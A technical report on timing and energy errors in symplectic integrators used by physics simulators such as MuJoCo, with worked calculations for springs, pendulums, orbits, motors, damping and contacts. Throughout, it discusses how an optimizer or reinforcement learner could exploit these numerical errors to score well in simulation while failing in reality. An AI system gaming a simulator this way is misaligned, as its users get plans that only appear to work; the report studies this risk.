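# Timing error in energy-conserving simulators, and whether an optimizer can exploit it

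## What a symplectic integrator preserves and what it gets wrong

A physics simulator computes how a mechanical system, such as a pendulum, a robot arm or a planet, moves under the forces acting on it. The integrator is the part of the simulator that advances the motion in time. Every integrator makes small errors, and over a long run the kind of error matters as much as its size. With a symplectic integrator, the simulated system keeps almost exactly the right energy for a very long time, but it runs slightly fast or slightly slow.

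### Motion in steps

The simplest system that shows the effect is a mass on a spring, sliding on a frictionless table. Its state, meaning everything we need to know at one instant to work out all later motion, consists of two numbers. These are its position x, measured from the point where the spring is relaxed, and its velocity v. A robot's state is a longer list, mostly of joint positions and velocities.

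The mass m, moving at velocity v, has kinetic energy ½mv², and the spring, of stiffness k, stores potential energy ½kx² when stretched or compressed by x. Without friction, energy moves between these two forms and the total stays constant. The mass oscillates at an angular frequency of ω = √(k/m) radians per second, so a full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. Its acceleration is −ω²x, so the further it is from its rest position, the harder the spring pulls or pushes it back.

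A cosine gives this system's position at every future time, but most systems of practical interest have no such formula. Bucknell University's *Numerical Iteration*, a course text, describes the usual alternative, which is to break the motion into discrete time steps. The time step, h, is the simulated time that the integrator covers in one update. The force changes continuously during that time because the mass is moving, but the program evaluates it at only one or two instants and treats it as constant in between. This approximation causes the integration error.

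### Three update rules

Write x and v for the current values and x′ and v′ for the values one time step later. Explicit Euler, the most obvious rule, computes both new values from the old ones:

v′ = v − hω²x  
x′ = x + hv

Semi-implicit Euler, also known as symplectic Euler, differs in a single symbol. It updates the velocity and then moves the position with the *new* velocity:

v′ = v − hω²x  
x′ = x + hv′

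The Verlet method, or leapfrog, splits the velocity update in half and puts the position update in the middle:

v½ = v − (h/2)ω²x  
x′ = x + hv½  
v′ = v½ − (h/2)ω²x′

Explicit Euler and semi-implicit Euler are first-order rules and Verlet is second-order, so over a fixed stretch of time, halving the time step roughly halves the error of both Euler rules and quarters that of Verlet. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, trace Verlet's scheme back to the *Principia*, where Newton used it to prove that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

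Semi-implicit Euler is the symplectic integrator a roboticist is most likely to use. *Computation*, a chapter in the manual for the robotics and machine learning simulator MuJoCo, calls it "strictly better" than explicit Euler "and standard in physics simulation", and MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler. For most models, the manual recommends an integrator that adds a correction for damping and other forces that depend on velocity. A frictionless spring has no such forces, so for it this integrator reduces to plain semi-implicit Euler. DART, another robotics simulator, also uses semi-implicit Euler by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

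### What "symplectic" means

Each state of the spring is a point in a plane with position on one axis and momentum (mass times velocity) on the other. A set of slightly different starting states forms a small patch in this plane. As these states evolve under frictionless mechanics, the patch moves and may stretch into a sliver, but its area never changes. An integrator is symplectic if its update rule also preserves this area. With several moving parts, there is one such plane for each position coordinate and its momentum, and the conserved quantity is the sum of the patch's projected areas on these planes, each counted with a sign for its orientation.

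Semi-implicit Euler preserves area because each of its two lines slides the patch in layers, like a deck of cards pushed askew. The first line changes the velocity by an amount that depends only on position, and the second changes the position by an amount that depends only on the new velocity. Sliding layers over each other doesn't change the area. Verlet consists of three such slides. Explicit Euler differs only in its second line, which uses the old velocity, so the two lines no longer act as one slide followed by another. For the spring, each explicit Euler step multiplies the area of every patch by 1 + h²ω².

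Preserving area matters because it helps limit the energy error. Hairer and colleagues prove that for a frictionless system with smooth forces, the energy error of the Verlet method stays below a constant times h², plus a remainder that is tiny for small steps, over extremely long simulated times. A comparison in the same article suggests that the formula's accuracy alone doesn't explain this. They simulated a planet on an elongated orbit with Verlet and with a non-symplectic rule of the same order, due to Runge. The two methods gave identical first steps and very similar results for the next few, but the orbit from Runge's rule later deteriorated badly.

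### A thousand steps of a spring

The numbers in this example are this report's own calculations from the three update rules. The time step is set so that hω = 0.1, which gives about 63 steps per cycle. Hairer and colleagues mention larger values, around 0.5 for the fastest vibration in the system, as routine in molecular dynamics. The mass starts displaced and at rest, and the simulation runs for 1,000 steps. In that time, the true oscillation turns through 100 radians, or about 16 cycles.

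With explicit Euler, the cross terms in v′² + ω²x′² cancel, leaving (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²). When hω = 0.1, each step therefore multiplies the energy by exactly 1.01. This one per cent error compounds, so after 1,000 steps the energy has grown by a factor of about 21,000 without any external force. The mass then swings about 145 times as far as it did at the start.

For the spring, semi-implicit Euler exactly conserves v² + ω²x² − hω²xv, which is close to the true energy, proportional to v² + ω²x², but not the same. The extra term is never larger than hω/2 times the sum of the other two, and hω/2 is 5% here. The true energy therefore oscillates by about 5% around its starting value, twice per cycle, without drifting, even over a million steps.

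The simulated mass swings slightly too fast. In one time step the true oscillation advances by 0.1 radians and the simulated one by 0.1000417, so the simulation's frequency, called the numerical frequency, is slightly too high. After 1,000 steps the simulation is about 0.042 radians ahead. The angle by which a simulated oscillation leads or lags the true one is called the phase error. Dividing the phase error by ω gives the timing error, which is the difference between the simulated and true times of an event such as the mass passing through the centre. For a spring that swings once per second, the run lasts about 16 seconds and the timing error at the end is 6.6 milliseconds.

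| Rule | Energy over 1,000 steps | Phase error at the end | Timing error at one cycle per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | grows about 21,000-fold | 0.33 radians behind | 53 ms late |
| Semi-implicit Euler | within about 5% | 0.042 radians ahead | 6.6 ms early |
| Verlet | within 0.25% | 0.042 radians ahead | 6.6 ms early |

The last two rows deserve a second look. Verlet's energy is about twenty times better than that of semi-implicit Euler, and its phase error is the same. Hairer and colleagues supply the reason when they rewrite Verlet with the velocities assigned to the half-way points between the steps. In that form its arithmetic is line for line that of semi-implicit Euler. The two rules trace the same kind of motion at the same rate, and most of the 5% wobble comes from pairing each position with a velocity that really belongs half a step earlier. (Anyone who codes the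 example will find the semi-implicit positions a further 0.05 radians ahead, for the same reason. That offset is there from the start and does not grow.)

This six-millisecond lead grows in proportion to the length of the run, for reasons given in the next section. After about 75,000 steps, or 1,200 cycles, it reaches half a cycle. The simulated mass is then at the far left when the real one would be at the far right, although the energy is still within 5%.

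### Why the right energy does not mean the right time

When the axes are scaled so that the path is a circle, the spring's true motion in the plane of position and momentum is a steady rotation around the centre. Rotations by 0.1 radians and by 0.1000417 radians both preserve area. Area preservation stops the path from spiralling outwards or inwards, but it does not constrain how quickly the state travels around it.

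Hairer and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a planet's orbit with the Verlet method. The energy error stayed small and did not drift, but a vector that marks the orbit's orientation drifted steadily. In *Forward Symplectic Integrators and the Long Time Phase Error in Periodic Motions*, Scuro and Chin describe an ellipse that keeps its size but slowly rotates. They attribute the rotation directly to phase error, and conclude that phase error matters more than energy error for long-run accuracy.

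For time-reversible symplectic methods such as Verlet, the energy error remaining after one full period is smaller than the phase error by a factor of at least the time step squared. The energy deviates from its true value during the cycle and then returns almost exactly to it, while the phase error remains and the next cycle adds to it. A flat energy log is therefore good evidence that the simulation is not losing energy, but almost no evidence that its timing is accurate.

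Symplectic integrators became popular despite their timing error partly because many of their users never needed accurate timing. Hairer and colleagues point out that people in molecular dynamics want averages such as temperature and have little interest in the path of any single trajectory. A simulated argon crystal can have every atom in the wrong place at a given instant and still have the right temperature. But a robot that has to catch a ball does need accurate timing.

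### What an optimizer could gain

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring behavior in the simulator, such as trajectory optimization (which adjusts a planned sequence of controls), evolution, or reinforcement learning. MuJoCo's manual lists designing control strategies through numerical optimization, with the simulator running in the optimizer's inner loop, as one purpose of simulation.

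An engineer who tests a few designs by hand will probably never find a flaw in the integrator. A search that tries an enormous number of behaviors and keeps whichever score well is much more likely to find one. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the computer graphics researcher Sims presents an early example from the 1990s, in which he selected simulated creatures for behaviors such as swimming, walking and jumping. He links to a reel of outtakes in which the creatures evolved unexpected ways to cheat. This example illustrates a general risk of search, but it doesn't show that anything ever benefited from a timing error.

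Integration error could hand an optimizer two quite different things.

An optimizer can exploit explicit Euler to gain energy from nothing. A controller can get a large swing just by leaving the spring alone, because the integrator adds energy at every step. The gain compounds without limit and raises any score that rewards speed, height or distance. A symplectic integrator prevents this, at least for the frictionless systems that the theorem covers. (Motors, friction and contacts complicate this, and a separate section discusses them.) The energy still oscillates, so in the spring example a plan that ends at the peak has about 5% more energy than it should. The plan can gain this extra energy only once, and a smaller time step reduces the amount.

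A phase error can also make an event happen at the wrong moment. Suppose the mass swings one metre to either side, and a plan calls for a gripper to close on it at a fixed time near the end of the 1,000 steps. If the mass is passing through the centre at full speed, a phase error of 0.042 radians puts it about 4 centimetres from its true position. If it is at the end of its swing, where it hardly moves, the same error displaces it by less than a millimetre. A catch that succeeds in the simulator might therefore miss in reality, or the error might make no difference. The plan would pass an energy check either way, because the phase error adds no energy.

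Deciding whether such a plan counts as an exploit would require comparing it with the alternatives and defining "exploit" more carefully than this example needs. The example does raise the question of how much an optimizer can still gain from timing errors once a symplectic integrator has capped its gains from energy errors.

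## Calculating how fast the timing error grows

The simulated spring moved ahead of the true one by the same 0.0000417 radians at every step, so its lead grew in proportion to the length of the run. The gain is constant because the integrator follows the exact motion of a spring whose mass and stiffness differ slightly from those of the true spring. For any smooth, frictionless mechanism, a symplectic integrator with a small time step always follows the motion of a slightly altered system almost exactly. Knowing the altered system's equations makes it possible to calculate the timing error before running the simulation.

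### The system the integrator really follows

Ordinary error analysis measures how far the computed state is from the true one. In backward error analysis, one instead looks for slightly different equations of motion that lead exactly from each computed state to the next. The system with those equations is called the modified system.

The spring shows how to find it. Over one time step, the true motion takes position and velocity, to second order in h, to

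x + hv − ½h²ω²x  
v − hω²x − ½h²ω²v

Explicit Euler leaves out the h² terms, so it lands too far out by ½h²ω²x in position and by ½h²ω²v in velocity. A system that moves this way of its own accord needs an extra term in each equation. A rate that acts for a time h contributes h times itself, so the extra terms are ½hω²x and ½hω²v. With a dot for rate of change, the modified system is

ẋ = v + ½hω²x  
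v̇ = −ω²x + ½hω²v

This equation describes a spring whose friction adds energy instead of removing it. For the earlier run of 1,000 steps at hω = 0.1, it predicts that the swing grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, compared with 145 in the simulation.

Semi-implicit Euler moves the position with the new velocity, which adds −h²ω²x to the position. Its miss is then −½h²ω²x in position and +½h²ω²v in velocity, and the modified system becomes

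ẋ = v − ½hω²x  
v̇ = −ω²x + ½hω²v

Only one sign has changed. The extra terms now squeeze positions together at the same rate as they spread velocities apart, so areas in the position-velocity plane stay the same. For a unit mass, these are also the equations of motion of a frictionless system with energy ½v² + ½ω²x² − ½hω²xv. This energy is half the quantity that semi-implicit Euler conserves exactly on a spring.

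*Backward Error Analysis for Numerical Integrators* (Reich, 1999) gives a simple recursion for the corrections after these first ones. Each round follows the best modified system found so far for one time step, takes the difference between the result and the integrator's own step, divides it by the appropriate power of h, and adds it as the next correction. If the integrator is symplectic, both steps preserve area, and Reich uses this to show that every correction comes from an energy function. The modified system is therefore also a frictionless mechanical system, and it conserves a modified energy that differs slightly from the true energy, which gives the long-term energy guarantee.

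The series of corrections usually diverges. Hairer and colleagues give an example where the corrections shrink at first and then grow without limit, so it is best to stop near the smallest one. With a well-chosen stopping point, the mismatch per step is at most a constant times h·e^(−h₀/h), where h₀ depends on the system and the method. Halving the time step squares the exponential factor, so the mismatch soon becomes negligible for small steps. The proven constants are of little practical use, though, and Reich calls his own "rather pessimistic".

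For the Verlet method and a unit mass, the modified energy is

½p² + V + h²(p²V″/12 − V′²/24) + terms in h⁴ and beyond

where p is the momentum, V the potential energy, V′ its slope and V″ its curvature. This holds for the form of Verlet given earlier, which starts and ends with a velocity update. The coefficients come from McLachlan, Perlmutter and Quispel (2001), in *On the Nonlinear Stability of Symplectic Integrators*. (Hairer and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, which contradicts their own equations of motion and would make the frequency error of a spring three times too large.)

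The first correction can be good enough even for coarse steps. Hairer and colleagues simulated a pendulum with h = 0.9, about seven steps per small swing, and compared the computed points with the exact motion of the modified system, keeping terms only up to h². They report "surprisingly good agreement".

### The frequency of a simulated spring

For a spring, V″ = ω² and V′ = ω²x. The correction raises the kinetic term by a fraction of (hω)²/6 and lowers the potential term by (hω)²/12, so Verlet simulates a slightly lighter mass on a slightly softer spring. The lighter mass has the larger effect, so the oscillation speeds up by a fraction of about (hω)²/24.

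The exact numerical frequency takes only a few lines. Both Verlet and semi-implicit Euler produce positions that satisfy

xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁ = −h²ω²xₙ

Let ωₕ be the numerical frequency, so that the oscillation turns through an angle ωₕh in each step, and try xₙ = cos(nωₕh). The two outer terms add up to 2cos(ωₕh)·xₙ, which leaves 2 − 2cos(ωₕh) = h²ω². The left side equals 4sin²(ωₕh/2), so

sin(ωₕh/2) = hω/2

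A sine is always smaller than its angle, so ωₕ is larger than ω and the simulation runs fast. Chin and Scuro, in *Exact evolution of time-reversible symplectic integrators and their phase error*, derive the same frequency from the matrix that advances the state by one step, and give the expansion

ωₕ = ω(1 + (hω)²/24 + 3(hω)⁴/640 + …)

They also show that for a spring, this series does converge for every hω below 2. At 2 the method becomes unstable. Just below that limit, the simulated spring reverses direction at nearly every step and oscillates about 57% too fast.

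Some symplectic integrators run slow, such as the implicit midpoint rule. It evaluates the force and velocity halfway between the old and new states. The new state isn't known yet, so each step requires solving an equation. The simulated frequency ωₕ of a spring satisfies tan(ωₕh/2) = hω/2. The tangent of a small positive angle is larger than the angle, so ωₕ is less than ω. For small hω, ωₕ ≈ ω(1 − (hω)²/12). This error is twice the size of Verlet's and has the opposite sign.

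For a run of length T, the timing error under Verlet or semi-implicit Euler is therefore about T(hω)²/24. With N steps per cycle, hω = 2π/N, so the simulation runs ahead by about 1.64/N² of the elapsed time.

Take a vibration at 5 Hz, simulated for 10 seconds.

| Rule | h = 2 ms (100 steps per cycle) | h = 10 ms (20 steps per cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| Verlet, semi-implicit Euler | 1.6 ms early | 41 ms early |
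| Implicit midpoint | 3.3 ms late | 81 ms late |

One cycle lasts 200 ms, so 41 ms is about a fifth of a cycle. If a plan needs the vibrating part to be at the centre of its swing, the part would instead be most of the way to one end. A lead of 2 ms is about a hundredth of a cycle, which would be acceptable for many tasks.

For a given time step and run length, the timing error grows with the square of the frequency, and the phase error with its cube. If a structure has one vibration at 1 Hz and another at 5 Hz, a 10-second simulation with a 10 ms time step ends with the slow vibration 1.6 ms early and the fast one 41 ms early. Correcting the simulator's clock by a constant factor could fix only one of them. The two vibrations also shift relative to each other, so they may peak together in the simulator but not in the real structure.

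### Linear growth beyond the spring

The spring is a special case because we can solve it exactly. Theorem 5.5 of Hairer and colleagues extends the linear law to a much larger class called integrable systems, in which suitable coordinates turn the motion into steady rotation around one or more circles. Each circle has an angle, which advances at a constant rate, and an action, a constant that measures the size of that part of the motion. The spring has one circle, and its action is its energy divided by ω. A planet orbiting a fixed sun is also integrable.

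The theorem applies to the Verlet method with a sufficiently small time step, and it requires an energy function that is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it around every point. The frequencies must also stay clear of simple whole-number ratios. Formally, there must be a nearby set of frequencies ω* for which every combination k·ω* with whole-number coefficients k, not all zero, is at least γ|k|^(−ν) in size, for some positive constants γ and ν. The starting frequencies must lie within c|log h|^(−ν−1) of ω*. Then, for all times t up to h⁻²,

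error in position and momentum ≤ C·t·h²  
error in the actions ≤ C·h²

The constants depend on the system, and the theorem doesn't supply their values.

Only the first bound grows with time. The simulated motion keeps the right size while its angles run steadily ahead or behind. For the spring, the steadily growing part of the position error can reach Aω³th²/24, where A is the amplitude, which gives the constant explicitly. In units where ω = 1, the earlier run with h = 0.1 reaches the time limit of 100 after only 1,000 steps. By then the theorem's bound on the position error has grown to C, which does not depend on the time step. The spring formula remains valid beyond the limit, but for other systems the theorem alone guarantees nothing about the later path.

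A system with a single frequency satisfies the condition on ratios automatically. The condition matters more with several frequencies, because resonance between them can let small errors build up. Almost every set of frequencies satisfies it for some γ if ν is large enough, but for any fixed γ and ν, sets that violate it lie arbitrarily close to every set that satisfies it. The theorem extends to an integrable system plus a disturbance, with growth still linear, as long as the disturbance is no larger than some positive power of h.

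Hairer and colleagues again compared Verlet, which is symplectic, with Runge's rule, which is not. They simulated a three-particle Toda lattice, a ring of particles with exponential forces between neighbours. The lattice is integrable, with as many conserved quantities as particles. With h = 0.02, Verlet's error grew linearly over about 100 time units, while the error of Runge's rule grew quadratically.

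With a typical non-symplectic method, the energy and the other conserved quantities drift at a steady rate. In most systems the frequency depends on them, so it drifts steadily too, and the accumulated timing error grows as the square of the time. A spring is an exception because its frequency is the same at every amplitude. Even explicit Euler, which multiplied the spring's energy by 21,000, fell behind by the same angle in every step.

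### A pendulum's error depends on how far it swings

A pendulum swings more slowly the further it swings, and its timing error changes with amplitude as well. One can calculate the error from the modified energy by finding the curve of constant modified energy through the starting state and working out how long the modified system takes to go around it once. For a pendulum released at rest from a moderate angle A, in radians, Verlet's fractional speed-up comes to about

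(hω₀)²/24 × (1 − A²/8)

where ω₀ is the angular frequency of very small swings. The table gives results of the full calculation, to order h², for a pendulum with small swings at 1 Hz and a time step of 10 ms.

| Release angle | True period | Timing error after 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.00 s | 16.4 ms early |
| 90° | 1.18 s | 11.3 ms early |
| 150° | 1.76 s | 1.6 ms early |
| 170° | 2.44 s | 3.5 ms late |

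The timing error changes sign at a release angle of about 157°. Near the bottom of the swing, gravity pulls the pendulum back as a spring would, and Verlet makes it move too fast. Near the top, gravity pushes it away from the balance point, and Verlet makes it fall too slowly. A pendulum released close to the top spends most of its time there, so its simulated swing is too slow overall. An optimizer that can choose the amplitude therefore also controls the size of the timing error, and sometimes its sign.

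Semi-implicit Euler has a further problem with pendulums because its positions and velocities are half a step apart. This mismatch only gives a spring a fixed offset, but for a pendulum it is equivalent to starting with slightly the wrong energy, and a pendulum's frequency depends on its energy. If the pendulum starts at rest, the effect disappears at first order in h. If it starts in motion, the rate error is usually proportional to h, whereas Verlet's is proportional to h².

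For strongly nonlinear motion, the spring formula can seriously underestimate the timing error of semi-implicit Euler, the integrator that robotics simulators most often use. Suppose the same 1 Hz pendulum starts at 45° on its way up, with enough speed to reach 90°. At a time step of 10 ms, semi-implicit Euler makes it swing about 0.6% too fast, so it leads by about 60 ms after 10 seconds. With Verlet, the lead from the same start is about 0.2 ms. If the pendulum starts on its way down, semi-implicit Euler makes it swing too slowly by about the same 0.6%.

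### Why the energy record says so little about timing

The spring shows why the energy error left after a full period is smaller than the phase error by at least the factor of h² that Scuro and Chin found. Under Verlet, the simulated spring's energy rises and falls within each cycle by an amount proportional to h². After one true period, the simulated spring has completed one cycle and is ahead by a small angle, also proportional to h². Its energy differs from the starting value only by the change over that angle. Multiplying the two factors of h² gives an energy error proportional to h⁴.

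With hω = 0.1, the phase error after one cycle is 0.0026 radians. The energy at that point is off by at most about 7 parts in a million, or about 2 parts in a hundred million if the mass started at rest. An engineer who logs the energy once per cycle would therefore see an almost constant value. An engineer who logs it at every step would see the wobble, and for a single spring could use its size to calculate hω and then the timing error. This is harder in a larger system because the total energy mostly reflects the parts that hold the most of it. A light, fast vibration can be well ahead of its correct phase with little effect on the total.

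The midpoint rule is a more extreme case. On a spring, it conserves the true energy exactly for any time step, but its timing error is twice Verlet's.

Planetary orbits show that there is more than one way to be out of phase. A planet bound to a fixed sun traces the same ellipse forever. (Theorem 5.5 doesn't apply to this case directly, because the orbit has two identical frequencies, but Hairer and colleagues explain that its conclusion still holds, since Verlet conserves angular momentum exactly.) Chin, in *The physics of symplectic integrators*, calculates how fast Verlet makes this ellipse turn. With N equal steps per orbit, his result for small steps becomes

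turn per orbit ≈ (2π³/N²) × (1 + e²/4)/(1 − e²)³ radians

where e is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very elongated ellipse. At e = 0.9 and 10,000 steps per orbit, the ellipse turns by about 0.006 degrees per orbit, or 6 degrees in a thousand orbits. At e = 0.6 with the same number of steps, it turns about 42 times more slowly.

Most of the turning happens while the planet is close to the sun, where the force changes fastest. The number of steps per cycle is therefore a poor guide to the error when motion combines long quiet stretches with short periods of rapid change. Even with ten thousand steps per orbit, only a small share fall where the error arises.

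A higher-order method isn't necessarily better on timing either. Chin notes that Forest and Ruth's integrator, the first fourth-order symplectic one, rotates the ellipse much more per orbit than the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which isn't symplectic. He attributes this to designers having studied energy errors extensively and phase errors hardly at all. Some integrators now cancel much of the phase error.

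Some methods designed for this problem conserve the energy exactly and also keep the ellipse from turning. The planet then stays on the correct path forever, but Chin points out that it is at the wrong point on that path at any given time, and that this error grows with the length of the run. The error would show up only in a comparison with the planet's true position at a known time, not in a check of the energy or of the orbit's shape and orientation.

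### Chaotic motion

The linear law depends on the motion being regular, meaning that two almost identical starting states stay close together or separate only in proportion to time. The small errors from each step then add up, and the total grows steadily. In chaotic motion, almost identical states separate exponentially, so each step's error keeps growing after the integrator makes it, and the early errors soon dominate the total.

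If an error of one part in a million grows by a factor of e every second, it reaches the size of the motion itself after about 14 seconds. Halving the time step of a second-order method divides the initial error by four, which delays this by only 1.4 seconds. If the error grew linearly instead, the same change would make the usable run four times as long.

The modified system still exists for chaotic motion, and its energy still stays nearly constant for a very long time, but the simulation no longer follows the true path a little early or a little late. In the most thoroughly chaotic systems, called uniformly hyperbolic, every small difference either grows or shrinks exponentially from one pass through a chosen cross-section of the motion to the next. Reich shows that the computed path of such a system stays close to *some* exact path of the true system for an exponentially long time. That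 exact path generally starts from a slightly different state than the one the user specified.

This is enough for calculating averages. Reich tested it on a well-known chaotic problem, the orbit around a centre of attraction of a body whose inertia differs between directions. From four starting points with the same energy, the average distance from the centre converged to about 1.33, with a tolerance of 0.04. Few practical mechanisms provably meet his conditions, so for most the result is only a plausible guide.

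The existence of an exact path near the simulated one is much less reassuring when a plan depends on one particular event, because a real machine set up in the planned starting state won't follow that path for long. For a chaotic mechanism such as a double pendulum swinging hard, a predicted lead in milliseconds is meaningful only early in the run, while the accumulated error is still small. After that, the simulated event and the real one may not correspond at all.

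## Checking whether the energy guarantee covers the simulated task

The energy guarantee is a theorem that assumes a frictionless system with smooth forces, advanced by a symplectic integrator in small, equal steps. A robot has motors, damped joints, feet that strike the floor, and an inertia that depends on its pose, each of which breaks one of these assumptions. Some of these only change how the energy should vary in a correct simulation, while others let the integrator add or remove energy that no force accounts for.

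### Inertia that depends on the pose

A mass on a spring has the same inertia at every position, but an arm is harder to turn at the shoulder when the elbow is straight than when it is bent. The mass matrix M(q) collects these inertias as a function of the joint positions q. Semi-implicit Euler preserves area for the spring because the velocity change depends only on position. When M(q) changes with position, the acceleration also contains centrifugal and Coriolis terms, which depend on velocity, so this reasoning no longer applies.

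The loss of area preservation has a measurable effect even with one joint. Let its inertia be m(q) and its velocity v. Expanding one step of semi-implicit Euler in powers of h, as in the previous section, and adding up the energy change over a full cycle gives, to first order in h,

ΔE = −(h/6) ∮ m″(q) v⁴ dt

where m″ is the curvature of the inertia as a function of q. For constant inertia this is zero. Otherwise the energy usually drifts, and the direction depends on how the inertia curve bends where the joint moves fastest.

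Suppose a crank that pushes a piston back and forth has inertia proportional to 1 + 0.2 sin²q and is simulated with a time step of 2 ms. Spinning freely at 10 radians per second, it at first loses about 0.17% of its energy per second. The loss slows as the crank slows, and totals about 14% after 100 seconds. If a spring instead holds the crank near its position of greatest inertia, so that it swings at 5 Hz with a peak speed of 10 radians per second, it gains about 0.8% per second. An optimizer that can choose where a mechanism swings can therefore choose whether the integrator removes or adds energy. When the energy drifts, the timing error usually grows with the square of the time, as with other non-symplectic methods.

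MuJoCo's manual describes a larger case, a sample model of a multi-link pendulum. The simulation diverges quickly under Euler and under `implicitfast`, which the manual recommends for most models, and loses energy under `implicit`. It conserves energy well under RK4, the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which isn't symplectic either.

Symplectic integrators for such systems exist. The usual ones are variational integrators, which derive their update rule from an approximation of the principle of least action. The manual describes them as "necessarily implicit when the inertia is configuration-dependent", meaning that every step requires solving an equation. *Simpson variational integrator for nonlinear systems* (2025) constructs an implicit one for a spinning top described by three angles.

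Tao (2016), in *Explicit symplectic approximation of nonseparable Hamiltonians*, calls it a common misunderstanding that symplectic integration must be implicit in these cases. His method carries two copies of the state, one with position q and momentum p, the other with position x and momentum y. If H is the system's energy function, the doubled system has energy

H(q, y) + H(x, p) + (B/2)(|q − x|² + |p − y|²)

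Under the first term, q and y stay fixed while p and x change at a constant rate. Under the second, p and x stay fixed while q and y change at a constant rate. The program can therefore advance both parts exactly without solving any equations. The third term couples the two copies with strength B and produces a rotation with a known formula. The method is symplectic in the doubled state, so it doesn't contradict MuJoCo's remark about variational integrators.

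For integrable systems, Tao derives an error bound proportional to T·hˡ·B after a time T, where l is the order of the method and B is the binding strength. The bound holds for a limited time, but in his tests the phase error kept growing linearly well beyond it. In a one-dimensional test, raising B from 20 to 160 raised the largest phase error about eightfold, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. But if B is too small, the copies drift apart.

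An integrator that preserves volume and is time-reversible can still let the energy error grow if it isn't symplectic. *On energy conservation of the simplified Takahashi–Imada method* (Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel, 2008) studies an integrator that has both properties but is not symplectic for more than one moving coordinate. Such methods can match symplectic ones on regular, reversible motion, but in chaotic motion the energy error typically grew like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of time. A robot model that conserves energy during a gentle swing may therefore not conserve it when the robot flails.

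### Motors and controllers

A motor does work on the robot, so the robot's energy should change. If the commands depend only on time, as in an open-loop plan, semi-implicit Euler still preserves area on a system with constant inertia. But the true system's energy is no longer constant, so the integrator has no fixed value to stay close to.

Power is force times velocity, so the work a motor does depends on when it pushes, and a timing error can become an energy error. In the earlier example, with a 5 Hz vibration and a 10 ms time step, the simulation was 41 ms ahead after 10 seconds, which is 1.29 radians of phase. Suppose a plan then applies a brief, weak, oscillating force exactly in phase with the simulated velocity. Average power is proportional to the cosine of the phase angle between force and velocity, so the real vibration receives only about 28% of the predicted energy. If the lead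 were more than a quarter of a cycle, the same commands would take energy out of the real vibration.

A feedback policy makes the force depend on the state. Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel show that a velocity update that depends on position remains symplectic if and only if the matrix of the force's derivatives is symmetric. For two joints, a small movement of the elbow must change the shoulder torque by as much as the same movement of the shoulder changes the elbow torque. Springs meet this condition, and so does the position term of a simple controller that pulls each joint towards a fixed target. A neural network generally doesn't, so its torques can add energy each time the robot goes through a closed loop of poses, in reality as well as in the simulator. An energy log alone doesn't distinguish this legitimate gain from numerical error.

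Actuator models add their own timing errors. In MuJoCo, a command to an actuator with internal state affects the force one time step later than it would with the `actearly` option enabled. At a time step of 2 ms, that delay is slightly longer than the 1.6 ms by which a 5 Hz vibration gets ahead in 10 seconds. The delay doesn't accumulate by itself, so it matters most in short tasks.

Changing the integrator can also change how often the controller is evaluated. MuJoCo's RK4 evaluates the whole dynamics several times per step, including any feedback law supplied as a callback, while the other integrators need the control only once. This may explain part of the difference between an RK4 run and a run with another integrator.

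### Damping and friction

With damping, energy should fall and areas in the position-velocity plane should shrink. The test is whether they do so at the right rate.

Consider a spring with a damper that adds −γv to the acceleration. MuJoCo's Euler integrator treats joint damping implicitly, using the new velocity, and the velocity update becomes

v′ = (v − hω²x)/(1 + γh)

For light damping, the energy then decays too slowly, with a relative error of γh/2, and the oscillation is too slow, with a relative error of γh/4. Both errors are proportional to h, whereas the frictionless speed-up of (hω)²/24 is proportional to h². Even a weak damper can therefore cause most of the timing error.

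A 1 Hz spring with γ = 0.2 per second loses about 63% of its amplitude in 10 seconds. At a 10 ms time step, the frictionless formula predicts that it finishes 1.6 ms early, but with implicit damping it finishes 3.4 ms late. If the integrator evaluates the damper at the old velocity instead, the damping error changes sign and the spring finishes 6.6 ms early. The energy error is small in comparison. With implicit damping, the spring ends with about 0.2% too much energy.

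A symplectic core can still help when damping is weak. Tao added slight damping to a simulated orbit around a black hole and compared his method with an earlier explicit one that wasn't symplectic. Over long times, his method had much smaller errors.

Dry friction is harder to handle because its force jumps when the direction of sliding reverses. This jump violates the theorem's smoothness assumption, as most contacts do.

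### Contacts

Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel cite an earlier study that found a random walk in the energy of a frictionless system with a non-smooth potential. Another study found the same in a non-holonomic system, a class that includes wheels rolling without slipping.

A puck hitting a springy bumper shows how this can happen even when the contact itself has no damping. Let ω be the frequency at which the puck would vibrate if it stuck to the bumper. During the step in which it enters, a fraction s of its travel lies inside the bumper, and during the step in which it leaves, a fraction s′ does. Working through the Verlet or semi-implicit Euler updates gives the exact ratio of outgoing to incoming kinetic energy:

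[1 − (hω)² s(1 − s)] / [1 − (hω)² s′(1 − s′)]

The result depends on where the impact falls between two time steps. If contact lasts about ten and a half steps, then hω is about 0.3 and the puck can gain or lose up to 2.3% of its energy in one bounce. With random impact times, the gains and losses largely cancel, and the typical error after 100 bounces is about 9%. But an optimizer can choose the impact times, and if it got the largest gain every time, thirty bounces would nearly double the energy. Real contact models usually dissipate energy, which could outweigh this gain or merely hide it in the log.

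MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records a practical example. In April 2026, the developers added the implicit midpoint rule for the rotation of free bodies. It conserved kinetic energy to machine precision when there was no external torque. In May they restricted its use because it held external forces constant during each step, which added energy in contacts and in fluids. In July they replaced it with an update that works in all these settings but mildly damps tumbling. They recommend RK4 for bodies that tumble for a long time in a vacuum.

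### Steps too long for the fastest vibration

The energy guarantee weakens well before hω reaches 2, the stability limit of Verlet and semi-implicit Euler on a spring. For Verlet, Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel give the largest relative energy error as (hω)²/(4 − (hω)²). This is 0.25% at hω = 0.1, 33% at hω = 1, and more than 900% at hω = 1.9. These errors are still bounded, but an optimizer that chooses when to measure could exploit a 33% fluctuation.

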